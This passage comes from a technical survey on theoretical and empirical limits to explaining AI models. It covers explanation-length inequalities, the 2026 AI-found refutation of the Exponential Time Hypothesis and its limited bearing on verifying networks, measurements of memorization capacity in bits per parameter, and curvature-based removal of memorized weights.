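Rao also states a lower bound on error for every function in a class, though it can hold only for some of them. The class contains functions of d real inputs whose output changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the claim is that any k-bit explanation of such a function has a worst-case error of at least a constant multiple of L/2^(k/d). The function that always outputs 0 belongs to this class for every L, and a few characters explain it with no error. A correct version would be that, for each explanation length, some function in the class has no good explanation of that length.

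Rao then argues that no regulator can have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error at once. Applying this to a particular system requires evidence that its function has no short description on the inputs that matter, and the complexity gap theorem does not provide that evidence.

### Suzuki and Wang's inequality

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, start from the task instead of the model. They argue that four conditions cannot all hold: the task is complex, the model performs well, its explanation is interpretable, and the explanation is completely faithful. Without trying to define interpretability, they require only that an explanation be short, since nobody can follow one that is too long to read.

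They estimate that a person reading without a break at 238 words a minute would read about four billion bits a year. At that speed, the 56 billion bits of a seven-billion-parameter model would take 14 years to read. The largest-of-four weight file would take about 35 minutes, but the reader would not understand the network any better afterward, so shortness is necessary for interpretability but not sufficient.

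A model in this framework gives each possible answer y to a prompt x a probability Q(y|x). An explanation is completely faithful for that prompt if a fixed interpreter can use it to compute all of these probabilities to any precision. Performance is measured by log-perplexity, −log2 Q(y|x), which is small when the model gave the correct answer a high probability. (Here it covers the whole answer, not each token separately.) C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y when given x. If the explanation takes E bits, then

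−log2 Q(y|x) + E + 2 log2(E + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c,

where c is a constant that does not depend on the model, the prompt or the answer. The same inequality holds on average over any distribution of prompts and answers.

The proof builds a program that prints the answer y. Anyone with the explanation can compute the probability of every possible answer. A standard coding method uses these probabilities to give each answer a code, with shorter codes for likelier answers. The code for y is about −log2 Q(y|x) bits long. The explanation and this code together determine y, so their combined length cannot be much less than that of the shortest program that prints y.

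### Choosing a measure of the task's complexity

Suzuki and Wang explain why they did not use a more obvious measure, the Kolmogorov complexity of the true distribution of answers. A model with an explanation shorter than this cannot match the true distribution exactly, so its average log-perplexity must be worse than the best possible, but the difference may be negligible.

Suppose a coin's probability of heads is 0.5 to a hundred decimal places, followed by a million random digits. An exact description takes about 3.3 million bits, but "heads half the time" predicts the tosses just as well for any practical purpose. Suzuki and Wang's example shifts a tiny amount of probability onto one answer that takes a very long program to print. This makes the exact distribution very complex, but a simple model remains almost optimal. The distribution's complexity therefore puts no useful limit on explanations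 of models that are very good but not optimal.

Entropy, the average log-perplexity of a perfect model, doesn't work either. No model can have an average log-perplexity below the entropy, so an inequality with entropy on the right-hand side would hold even if the explanation were empty. The average of C(y|x) can be larger than the entropy. For example, if the only correct answer to a question is a long random string, the entropy is zero and C(y|x) is about the length of the string. This proves that a gap is possible, but not that ordinary tasks have a large one.

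### How many bits the inequality forces

C(y|x) is never much larger than the length of the answer, because a program can contain the answer and print it. So the inequality never requires the explanation for a prompt to be much longer than the answer. Suzuki and Wang use an average of 4.6 characters per English word. With a space after each word and eight bits per character, this gives the following limits.

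| Answer | Most bits the inequality can force |
|---|---|
| A random seven-digit telephone number | 23 |
| 100 words | 4,480 |
| 500 words | 22,400 |
| A novel of 100,000 words | 4.5 million |

An explanation of 22,400 bits is about 500 words, or about two minutes of reading. It is one 2.5-millionth the size of the 56-billion-bit weight file. The full 22,400 bits would be required only if the answer were incompressible and the model were certain of it. Ordinary prose is easy to compress, which lowers C(y|x), and any uncertainty in the model lowers the requirement further.

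The constant c is negative and can remove what is left. In the proof, its magnitude is at least three times the length of the program that interprets explanations. A tighter calculation would subtract that length only about once, but a three-kilobyte interpreter would still cancel the entire 22,400 bits. An interpreter that could read explanations in ordinary English might have to be a language model itself, which would make the constant billions of bits in size.

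Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that nobody can compute the average of C(y|x) for a real task. They hypothesize that language has no short program, since computers wrote poor text until very large models arrived. That history may be evidence that a good model of language needs a lot of information in total. But a large total does not make the answer to any one prompt more complex than its own length, so the history does not support their conclusion that AI governance should assume that explanations are always incomplete.

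Their inequality becomes much stronger if we apply it to many prompts at once. They point out that a single explanation covering every prompt must satisfy the same inequality as an explanation for one prompt, but must account for all the answers together. We can treat a list of 1,000 questions as one prompt and the list of their answers as one answer. If the questions ask for 1,000 unrelated seven-digit telephone numbers, the answers almost certainly have a complexity of about 23,300 bits. A model that gives each correct number a probability of 90% has a total log-perplexity of only 152 bits. The explanation must supply the remaining 23,100 bits, minus a constant and a logarithmic term of about 30 bits.

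The constant matters less as the list grows. If a model reliably answers questions whose answers contain a billion bits of unrelated facts, a completely faithful explanation of the model must also contain about a billion bits. The model's weights must contain those bits too, so the parameter ceiling limits the length of explanation this argument can require.

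## Telling counting limits from computational hardness

Counting arguments set no minimum length for a certificate that a network never outputs 1, because one string could certify every network for which this is true. The certificate may still have to be long, because working out what the network's weights imply can take an enormous amount of computation. A computational limit of this kind has to cover a whole family of networks, because for any single network, either a program that always accepts or one that always rejects is immediately right, even if nobody knows which. Complexity theorists could prove few such limits, so they relied on hypotheses. In October 2026, AI systems refuted some of the most influential of these hypotheses.

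### Proving that a circuit never outputs 1

A Boolean circuit is satisfiable if at least one input makes it output 1, and that input is a short certificate. For an unsatisfiable circuit, the baseline is the brute-force proof, which consists of running the circuit on all 2^n inputs.

Williams (2010), in *Improving Exhaustive Search Implies Superpolynomial Lower Bounds*, observed that nobody knew how to improve even slightly on exhaustive search for general circuits with n inputs and a polynomial number of gates. He also proved that if an algorithm, or even a system of proofs of unsatisfiability, beat 2^n by more than every polynomial factor, then some problem in NEXP would have no polynomial-size circuits. NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions a checker can verify in exponential time.

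The argument assumes the opposite, that every problem in NEXP has small circuits. The exponentially long solutions to these problems would then have short descriptions, namely small circuits that compute their bits. Instead of reading a solution in full, a checker could guess such a circuit and make one check of whether a related circuit is unsatisfiable. A faster way to do this check would speed up every problem in NEXP. This contradicts the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that some problems need the extra time.

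### ETH and its stronger forms

The hypotheses concern k-CNF formulas. A k-CNF formula is an AND of clauses, where each clause is an OR of at most k variables or negated variables, such as (x OR NOT y OR z). The k-SAT problem is to decide whether some assignment of 0s and 1s to the formula's n variables makes every clause true.

| Hypothesis | Statement |
|---|---|
| Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) | For some c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps |
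| Strong form (SETH) | For every ε > 0, there is a k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps |
| Nondeterministic strong form (NSETH) | For every ε > 0, there is a k for which no sound checker can verify proofs of unsatisfiability for all unsatisfiable k-CNF formulas in 2^((1−ε)n) steps |

Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed ETH in 1999. Carmosino, Gao and colleagues introduced NSETH in *Nondeterministic extensions of the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis and consequences for non-reducibility* (2015). They stated it for formulas that are always true instead of never true, but De Morgan's laws turn one problem into the other. NSETH is the hypothesis that directly concerns certificates, and its time limit also restricts their length because the checker has to read them.

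Carmosino and colleagues considered NSETH plausible for much the same reasons as SETH. The savings of known k-SAT algorithms shrank toward nothing as k grew, and no known proof system guaranteed proofs much shorter than 2^n for large k. Other researchers had proved that in two restricted systems, tree-like and regular resolution, some formulas need proofs of about that size. Refuting NSETH would also prove a new lower bound on circuit size, which suggested that a refutation would be difficult to find.

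### The refutation of October 2026

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted ETH. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time. For any fixed k, the algorithm counts the satisfying assignments of a k-CNF formula with n variables and m clauses in

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

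steps. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, so the time eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every c > 0. But the improvement is very slow. If we ignore the constant inside the O, the exponent is still 97% of n at a million variables and 66% of n at 2^100 variables.

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) appeared a day later. An internal Claude model had found its core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. Both refutations have machine-checked proofs in Lean, although OpenAI's covers a slightly weaker bound.

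*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) explains that the Anthropic version reduces the counting problem to a sum over K tables, where each pair of tables shares a string of bits. Each way of filling in the shared strings selects one entry from every table. The selected entries are multiplied, and the products are added up over all the ways of filling in the strings. Doing this directly takes about 2^S steps, where S is the total number of shared bits.

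The algorithm replaces the tests of whether two tables agree on their shared string with a signed sum of terms that are easier to compute. It then merges groups of tables and repeats this on the merged tables. Each level of recursion squares the number of tables K that it can handle, which doubles log K, and divides the exponent per shared bit by √2. The exponent per bit therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√log K, which is where the √log n in the running time comes from.

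The new algorithm also refutes NSETH. A checker can verify that a k-CNF formula is unsatisfiable, without a certificate or any chance of error, by running the algorithm and confirming that the count is zero. A k-CNF formula has at most polynomially many different clauses, so for any ε between 0 and 1, the running time is below 2^((1−ε)n) once n is large enough. NSETH implies that this is impossible for some k, but the algorithm works for every k.

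The refutation also yields a circuit lower bound. Carmosino and colleagues had proved that if checkers can verify the unsatisfiability of 3-CNF formulas in 2^(εn) steps for every ε > 0, then some function computable in exponential time with an NP oracle has no linear-size circuits. The new algorithm meets this condition. The bound is far smaller than Shannon's 2^n/n, but Shannon's count doesn't place any hard function in a particular class.

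Formulas with clauses of unlimited length must be treated separately because the algorithm's running time depends on k. According to *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026), it remains open whether such formulas require about 2^n steps.

### Translating a network into a formula

To apply the new algorithm to a circuit, we first have to turn the circuit into a formula. The standard method, the Tseitin encoding, adds a new variable for the output of each gate. For a gate z = x OR y, three clauses force z to take the right value:

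- (NOT x OR z)
- (NOT y OR z)
- (x OR y OR NOT z)

An AND gate also takes three clauses. NOT gates need none, since clauses can contain negated variables. One last clause requires the final gate to output 1. The formula is then satisfiable exactly when the circuit is, and it has the same number of solutions, because the inputs determine the value of every other variable.

A circuit with n inputs and s gates becomes a formula with n + s variables. The four-gate majority circuit, for example, becomes one with seven variables and 13 clauses. An exhaustive search over the formula's variables would try 128 assignments, while the circuit's three inputs have only eight possible combinations of values.

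The new algorithm saves time relative to 2^(n+s), but a checker that runs the circuit on every input needs only 2^n runs. The number of clauses in a translated circuit is proportional to the number of variables, and in this case a slightly better bound applies. Strassle (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, gives it as 2^O(N/√log N) for N variables. Here N is n + s. If we write C for the constant inside the O and ignore smaller factors, the algorithm beats 2^n only when

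C × (n + s) < n × √log2(n + s).

Even if C were 1, a circuit with a million inputs would have to have fewer than about 3.7 million gates for the algorithm to help. Just combining all the inputs takes 999,999 two-input gates, which leaves little room for complicated computation. The number of gates allowed per input also grows extremely slowly with size. A formula with ten variables for every input bit would need more than 2^100 variables before the algorithm helped.

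Neural networks are far outside this range. The largest-of-four network of Gross and colleagues has 24 input bits and 8,320 parameters. If its circuit had just one gate per parameter, although the arithmetic requires many more, the new algorithm's bound with C equal to 1 would be about 2^2,300 steps, compared with 2^24 runs for brute force. For a language model with seven billion parameters and 16,000 input bits, the same calculation gives an exponent of about 1.2 billion, compared with 16,000 for brute force.

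Other problems face the same obstacle even though their translations are much smaller. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) considers problems in which the chosen points of a graph must form a connected piece. A natural formula for this records each point's parent in a tree, which takes about n log n variables for n points. The extra factor of log n cancels the √log n that the algorithm saves. Computational Complexity likewise reports that the algorithm gives nothing new for the traveling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

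Strassle avoids some of this overhead by extending the result to multitape Turing machines that guess a string and then check it. But the exponent in the simulation depends on the machine's total running time, even when it guesses few bits. A machine that guesses a 24-bit input and then runs a network on it still has to do the network's arithmetic, so the size of the network again determines the exponent.

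### The sizes at which the algorithm starts to help

A bound for large n may not apply to any formula people could write down. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate when its algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. The version in the main text tries every assignment whenever the formula has fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. The version in an appendix does so below 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms, so both versions are exhaustive search on any input that could physically exist.

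Majdoddin asks how large a formula must be before the proved bound for Anthropic's algorithm beats the best earlier algorithms. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, the threshold was originally about 2^33,858 clauses. More careful parameter choices and several proved improvements lower it to about 2^420. For general 3-SAT, Majdoddin estimates the improved threshold is still 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables.

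Better constants alone can't close this gap. A gain on general 3-SAT requires the exponent per shared bit to fall to around one ten-thousandth. Majdoddin proves that this exponent is at least 1/log2 K for a class of algorithms that includes Anthropic's. No algorithm in that class can gain on general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2^6,000 variables.

These comparisons also favor the new algorithms on networks, because they count every variable in the formula. Most variables in a translated network represent gates, which brute force doesn't have to search over. The refutation therefore removes a theoretical reason to expect long proofs, but it doesn't provide a shorter proof for any real network. A lower bound derived from ETH could still be true, even though its proof no longer works.

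### What the surviving hypothesis implies about networks

Brunner and colleagues propose replacing ETH with a weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. They prove that SH is equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any ε > 0, which rules out 2^(n^0.99), for example. The new algorithms don't contradict SH, because they only divide n by √log n, which grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n.

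This limit also provably transfers to some other problems. If we can quickly convert 3-SAT formulas into instances of another problem, and each instance's size is at most proportional to its formula's, then under SH the other problem also has no algorithm that runs in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps on instances of length L.

Networks meet this condition. For the clause (x OR NOT y OR z), a ReLU unit that computes y − x − z outputs 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. We can build one such unit for each clause and add a final ReLU unit that computes 1 minus the sum of their outputs. The network then outputs 1 exactly on the assignments that satisfy the formula. It has about four nonzero weights per clause, so the length of its description is proportional to the length of the formula.

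Under SH, then, no algorithm that runs in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps can decide for every network whether it ever outputs 1, where L is the length of the network's description. This limit concerns the hardest networks of each size, which may be ones built to encode difficult formulas. A trained network could be much easier to verify. SH also covers only algorithms that aren't given a certificate, so a similar limit on certificates would require a nondeterministic version of SH.

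### Williams's proof system

Ten years before the refutation of ETH, Williams got below 2^n time for small formulas by letting the checker toss coins. His certificate is the polynomial that encodes, for each setting of half the variables, how many settings of the other half satisfy the formula. To test it at a random point, the checker first turns the formula into arithmetic by replacing NOT x with 1 − x, x AND y with xy, and x OR y with x + y − xy. These expressions give the same results on 0s and 1s, but they also let the checker evaluate the formula at other numbers.

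The checker saves time by testing a single point, where it sums over the second half of the variables only once. This sum takes about 2^(n/2) evaluations of the formula. Computing all the counts without a certificate would take 2^(n/2) such sums.

For example, the formula x OR y has the arithmetic version x + y − xy. Setting y to 0 gives x and setting it to 1 gives 1, so the correct certificate is their sum, the polynomial x + 1. Its values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 2, so the formula has three satisfying inputs. Someone might falsely claim that the formula is unsatisfiable by submitting the polynomial 0. If the checker works modulo 101 and picks the point 5, it computes 6 from the formula instead of 0 and rejects the certificate. The false certificate passes only if the checker picks 100, since 100 + 1 is 0 modulo 101.

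Making the checker strictly sound would undo the saving. Two different polynomials of degree D agree on at most D points, so testing D + 1 points would rule out every false certificate. But D is generally at least about 2^(n/2), and each test takes about 2^(n/2) evaluations, so the total would be back to about 2^n.

Carmosino and colleagues had planned to propose similar hypotheses for checkers that toss coins, but Williams showed that these were false. They took this as a reason for caution about related assumptions. Williams's result does not refute NSETH, because NSETH concerns checkers that are never wrong.

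For a formula with m connectives, the full bound is 2^(n/2) times a polynomial in n and m. If m is 2^(δn), Williams gives the bound as 2^((1/2+O(δ))n), so the method beats 2^n only when δ is small.

This method gives no gain for a random table, because almost every function on n bits needs a formula with about 2^n/log2 n inputs at the bottom. With 20 input bits, that is about 243,000. The checker would have to evaluate this formula 1,024 times for its single test, which takes about 250 million steps. Writing out the table's 1,048,576 rows and counting the 1s would be much quicker.

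A network's function may be far from random, but its circuit can still be unsuitable for a short certificate. For the largest-of-four network, 2^(n/2) is just 4,096, compared with 16,777,216 inputs. But the certificate's length is also proportional to the degree of the arithmetic version of the circuit, which each level of AND or OR gates can double. The network carries out multiplications, sums and an exponential one after another, which takes more than 24 levels of gates, enough for the degree alone to exceed the number of inputs. For GPT-2, with about 16,000 input bits, even the 2^(n/2) factor would be 2^8,000 steps.

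### If satisfiability were easy

If an algorithm could solve every satisfiability problem almost instantly, a checker could use it to confirm that any given circuit never outputs 1, without needing a certificate. Every claim that proofs of this property must be long would then be false.

The pigeonhole bound on recovering a truth table holds however fast the checker is. Its proof doesn't use ETH or any other hardness hypothesis, so the October refutations don't affect it. The same is true of the limits on black-box queries.

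If a claimed limit on certificate length would disappear in a world where satisfiability is easy, its proof must depend on computational hardness, even if it also uses a counting argument.

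## Measuring how much of a trained model is memorized

The size of a weight file limits how much arbitrary information a network can hold, but training may not reach that limit. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce error, may not be able to store 16 bits about the training data in each 16-bit parameter. A model's memorization capacity is the largest number of bits about random data that it can store through training, and researchers have to measure it by experiment.

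### Filling a network with random data

The experiment uses data with no patterns, so knowing one sequence doesn't help predict another. In a typical version, each training sequence has 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits to specify, so a sequence takes 704 bits.

After training, the experimenter uses the model's predictions to encode the sequences. A sequence to which the model gives probability p takes about −log2 p bits. If a sequence takes 100 bits instead of 704, the model must have stored 604 bits about it. A sequence that takes more than 704 bits counts as zero stored bits. The experimenter adds up the stored bits, then repeats the training with larger datasets. The total rises with dataset size until it levels off at the model's capacity.

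*How much can language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2026; first version 2025) introduced this measurement. The experiments covered hundreds of transformers with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-style models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers doubled the size of the weights but raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so training used almost none of the extra precision.

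Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, obtained a similar figure of 3.95 bits when they trained all the weights of a model with 2.2 million parameters. They also measured LoRA adapters, which are small sets of new weights trained on top of a frozen model. The amount stored by one adapter with 197,000 parameters leveled off at 620,000, 620,000 and 653,000 bits for datasets of 1.4, 2.9 and 5.8 million bits. On random sequences outside the training data, the models saved less than a quarter of a bit each, so the stored bits were specific to the training set.

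A model that has stopped memorizing more when given more data may still memorize more if trained longer. The 2.2-million-parameter model stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000, and the total was still rising by a few percent each time the number of steps doubled. Morris and colleagues trained each model for a million steps.

If a model has perfectly memorized 800 sequences and any of them could come next, it still takes log2 800, or about 9.6, bits to specify which one. The model can therefore save at most 98.6% of a sequence's 704 bits. One of the adapters that Tan, Du and Feng trained on 800 sequences reached 98%.

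### Separating memorization from generalization

Ordinary text is harder to analyze. A model may encode a training sentence in few bits because it stored the sentence or because it learned English. Morris and colleagues separate the two using entropy, written H, which here means the average number of bits needed to specify the data X:

- Total memorization = H(X) − H(X | model)
- Unintended memorization = H(X | process) − H(X | process, model)
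- Generalization = total memorization − unintended memorization

The "process" is whatever generates the data, such as the rules and habits of English. Unintended memorization is the information about the training data that the model gives someone who already knows the process. When the tokens are random, knowing the process doesn't help predict them, so everything the model stores about them is unintended memorization.

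Nobody has a complete description of the process that produces English text, so a second language model, the reference model, stands in for it. If a sentence takes 200 bits to encode with the reference model and 150 with the trained model, the estimate is 50 bits of memorization. A weaker reference model that needed 230 bits would raise the estimate to 80, although the extra 30 bits would be knowledge of English. A reference model that had itself memorized the sentence would push the estimate toward zero. Measurements on text therefore depend on the choice of reference model, unlike measurements on random data.

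When Morris and colleagues trained models on increasing amounts of text, unintended memorization rose until it reached the models' capacity. With still more text, it fell and the models began to generalize, plausibly because a model without room for every sentence does better by storing patterns that many sentences share. A model trained on far more text than it can store may therefore memorize much less than its capacity allows.

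Memorization and the learning of general rules can develop together within a single training run. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, followed passages that the Pythia models, a family of open language models, could repeat word for word by the end of training. By step 10,000, the one-billion-parameter model already predicted more than 80% of the tokens in these passages correctly, and its score on a basic grammar test first leveled off at about the same point. The study sampled only 32 passages per category, but its results show no sign that the model learned general rules first and memorized afterward.

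### Why another measurement found 0.78 bits per parameter

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) adapted the method to small transformers that read four random tokens and predict one random label. They found a capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter, less than a quarter of the earlier figure. Several differences between the two experiments could contribute to the gap.

The first is size. Song and Ye made this measurement on networks with about 5,600 to 20,700 parameters. The smallest model in the work of Morris and colleagues was at least 24 times larger than any of them.

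Song and Ye also trained with two techniques that discourage memorization, dropout and weight decay. Dropout randomly switched off 20% of the activity in the network's feed-forward layers during training. Weight decay shrank every parameter by 0.1% at each step, so a parameter that training did not otherwise change would halve in about 700 steps. Tan, Du and Feng used neither in their capacity runs with adapters.

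Weight decay might matter because it limits how confident the network's predictions can be. Tan, Du and Feng attached an adapter to a frozen network with random weights. The network's output scale was so small that it could never give any token a probability above about 2%, and the adapter stored 0.71 bits per parameter. When they added one trainable number that multiplied the outputs, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter. Limiting the output scale can therefore produce a gap this large by itself, although nobody has shown that it did so in Song and Ye's networks.

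Song and Ye also trained for less time. They stopped when the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, had not improved appreciably for 100 passes through the data, and never went beyond 5,000 passes, or 95,000 steps for their largest dataset. Going from 16,000 to 256,000 steps raised the capacity of Tan, Du and Feng's full model by 30%, so training time could explain part of the gap but probably not most of it.

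Each example supplies one label worth 6.8 bits, compared with 704 bits for a sequence of 64 random tokens. Song and Ye also let scores go below zero, whereas the other method counts negative scores as zero. If a network gives the correct label a probability of one in a million, encoding it takes 19.9 bits, so the score is −13.1, which cancels almost two perfectly memorized labels.

Finally, Song and Ye used gated feed-forward layers, in which one set of signals multiplies another. For an earlier estimate of capacity, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with and without these layers on invented biographies with randomly chosen birth dates, employers and other details. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, both kinds of model stored about 2 bits per parameter. After 100 exposures, models without gated layers stored about 1 bit, and models with them stored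 about 1.3 times less. Gating alone is therefore unlikely to explain much of a fourfold difference.

| What the models stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|
| Facts from invented biographies, 1,000 exposures each | 2 |
| Random sequences, GPT-style models | About 3.6 |
| Random sequences, all weights of a 2.2-million-parameter model | 3.95 |
| Random sequences, LoRA adapters on the same model | 2.0 to 3.4 |
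| One random label per example, very small models | 0.785 |

Nobody has varied these factors one at a time to measure how much each contributes. Song and Ye use their figure only to compare their own networks, and describe it as the storage they achieved, not as an upper bound for the architecture. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the estimates of 2 and 3.6 bits into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. That range is reasonable for language models with long training, but a small or heavily regularized network can store much less per parameter.

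### From bits per parameter to a ceiling

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with eight billion parameters can store at most 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Its weight file takes 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so memorized data could account for at most 22.5% of it.

With GPT-2's vocabulary and input limit, 28.8 billion bits would cover less than one part in 10^4,803 of the truth table, even if each row took only one bit. If the model trained on 15 trillion tokens, it could store only one bit for every 520 of them.

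The figure of 28.8 billion bits is extrapolated from smaller models and assumes ordinary training, so a model trained with a better method might store more. The only proved upper limit is the size of the weight file, 128 billion bits.

Capacity limits how much a model can memorize. It does not measure how much of the model's behavior is memorized, because a model can use almost none of its capacity. For example, Tan, Du and Feng trained an adapter with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 three-digit additions, which raised accuracy on new additions from 77% to about 95%. To measure how much the adapter had memorized, they compared how well it encoded the training answers and an equal number of unseen ones, then subtracted the difference that adapters trained on other additions also showed. This left about 193 bits. At two bits per parameter, the adapter's capacity was about 4.4 million bits,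 so it used roughly one part in 23,000.

The same kind of adapter stored much more when the data required it. Tan, Du and Feng hid random two-digit codes in the training data for another task, and the adapter stored 92% of the codes' bits. It stored none when trained with a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the model's own correct answers, because the model almost never guessed a code. The amount memorized therefore depends on the data and the training method as well as the number of parameters.

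If an eight-billion-parameter model had stored 28.8 billion random bits, a certificate that reproduced them would have to be about 3.6 gigabytes long. Certificates for other claims might not need to include those bits.

The rest of the weight file may not consist of rules, since some of it is redundant and some may be left over from the random initial weights. Determining whether the rest of a model's behavior has a short description requires a different kind of evidence.

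### The bias toward simple functions

There is good evidence that training is far more likely to produce some of the functions an architecture can compute than others. The counting argument would apply directly to trained networks if all of these functions were equally likely.

In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) studied which functions networks compute when their weights are random. They began with the perceptron, which multiplies each of its n input bits by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the sum is above zero. They proved that if positive and negative weights are equally likely, the number of 1s in the perceptron's truth table is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 2^n − 1.

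We can check this with two input bits. Suppose the first weight has size a, the second has size b, and a is larger. There are four equally likely combinations of signs:

| First weight | Second weight | Inputs with output 1 | Number of 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| +a | +b | 01, 10, 11 | 3 |
| +a | −b | 10, 11 | 2 |
| −a | +b | 01 | 1 |
| −a | −b | None | 0 |

Each number of 1s from 0 to 3 occurs once. The general proof also fixes the sizes of the weights and shows that each combination of signs gives a different number of 1s.

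With seven input bits, the table has 128 rows, and a random perceptron outputs 0 on every input with probability 1/128. Filling in the table with coin flips would produce all 0s with probability 1/2^128. A perceptron can compute only seven functions with exactly one 1, and their probabilities add up to another 1/128. A very large number of functions have about as many 1s as 0s, so each of them is much less likely on average.

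A function that random weights produce with high probability also has a short description. At most 2^k functions can each have a probability of 2^−k or more, so a decoder that lists functions from most to least likely can identify any one of those functions from about k bits. The function that always outputs 0 can be identified with seven bits.

Networks with a hidden layer show a stronger bias. Mingard and colleagues sampled 100 million random networks with seven inputs and 64 hidden units. The most likely functions had the tables that a standard compression method could shrink the most, and the highest probability at each level of complexity fell as complexity rose. They also proved that 72 hidden units can compute every function on seven bits, so limited network size is not the main reason for the bias. Finally, they proved that in the limit of very wide networks, adding ReLU layers strengthens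 the bias toward tables with very unequal numbers of 0s and 1s.

However, a truth table can also be simple when it has equal numbers of 0s and 1s. Parity, for example, has a very small circuit. These results describe untrained networks, and they apply to trained ones only if training behaves roughly like drawing random networks until one fits the data. Mingard and colleagues offer some evidence that it does.

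Song and Ye's experiments provide later evidence from trained networks. Their main task is division modulo a prime number p. A network is trained on half of the possible problems and their answers, and it can either memorize the answers or learn the rule. With p = 107, memorizing the training answers takes about 38,400 bits. By their fit, a network with 137,000 parameters can store about 108,000 bits, almost three times as much. Yet in at least one of ten runs, a network of this size reached high accuracy on unseen problems no later than on the training problems. By the same estimate, the smallest networks to solve the task for several primes had slightly too few parameters to memorize the answers, so they must have found something more compact.

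Larger networks often memorized the answers first and learned the rule later, a pattern known as grokking. Song and Ye attribute the difference between larger and smaller networks to how fast they memorize compared with how fast they learn the rule. They measured memorization time by training networks on random labels, and found that memorization gets much faster as the data fill a smaller share of the network's capacity. Grokking began near the network size at which memorizing became as fast as learning the rule. Comparing the two speeds ranked the ten primes almost perfectly by the network size at which grokking began, but typically overestimated that size by about 48%.

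A network with enough capacity to memorize its training data may still learn a simple rule, but it may memorize first if that is quicker. Modular division has a short rule by design, so these experiments can't show how much of a language model's behavior a short rule can describe.

### Removing the weights that memorize

Another way to study the division is to remove the weights that seem to store particular examples and test what the model can still do. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) look for these weights using curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move in a given direction.

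The loss on a single memorized example rises sharply in certain directions in weight space, because small changes to the weights in those directions destroy the stored copy. These directions differ from example to example. If only one example in 10,000 depends on a direction, averaging over all the examples reduces the curvature in that direction by a factor of about 10,000, while a direction that most examples use keeps its curvature. Low average curvature is therefore a sign that few examples use a direction.

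Merullo and colleagues applied this to OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters:

1. They ran about 20 million tokens through the model and recorded the signals entering and leaving its MLP layers.
2. From these, they estimated the average curvature in each direction of the weight matrices.
3. In three late layers, they kept the directions with the highest curvature until these accounted for 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero in two of each layer's three matrices.

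On passages that the original model could continue word for word, the edit reduced exact recitation from 99.9% to 3.4%. On famous quotations, which were not used to tune the edit, it reduced exact recitation from 99.9% to 16.1%. Other abilities changed by very different amounts.

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
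| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Editing the model reduced its accuracy most on rare facts. Accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78%, but accuracy at naming a country's largest city barely changed. In one arithmetic problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

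This suggests that logical reasoning relies mostly on weights that many inputs share, while recalling rare facts relies on weights that few inputs use. The latter is consistent with the difficulty researchers have had in interpreting how networks look up facts. Arithmetic is harder to classify. The model may have memorized many separate sums, or it may have a precise general method that ordinary text seldom uses. Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open. A direction with low curvature can therefore be part of a rule, so losing a behavior when that direction is removed doesn't show that the behavior was incompressible.

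The 60% threshold also refers to curvature, so it doesn't mean 40% of the weights or behavior was memorized. As a side effect, the edit raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8.

A simpler edit worked about as well on the language model. It discarded the weakest components of the weight matrices without using any data, and reduced recitation to 3.0% for the passages and 17.5% for the quotations, with a perplexity of 22.5. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage in an image classifier trained with 10% of its labels deliberately wrong. Both edits reduced the share of wrong labels that the classifier reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%, but the classifier gave the true label for 66.5% of these images after the curvature edit and 58.9% after the simpler one. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7% with the curvature edit and to 67.8% with the simpler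 one.

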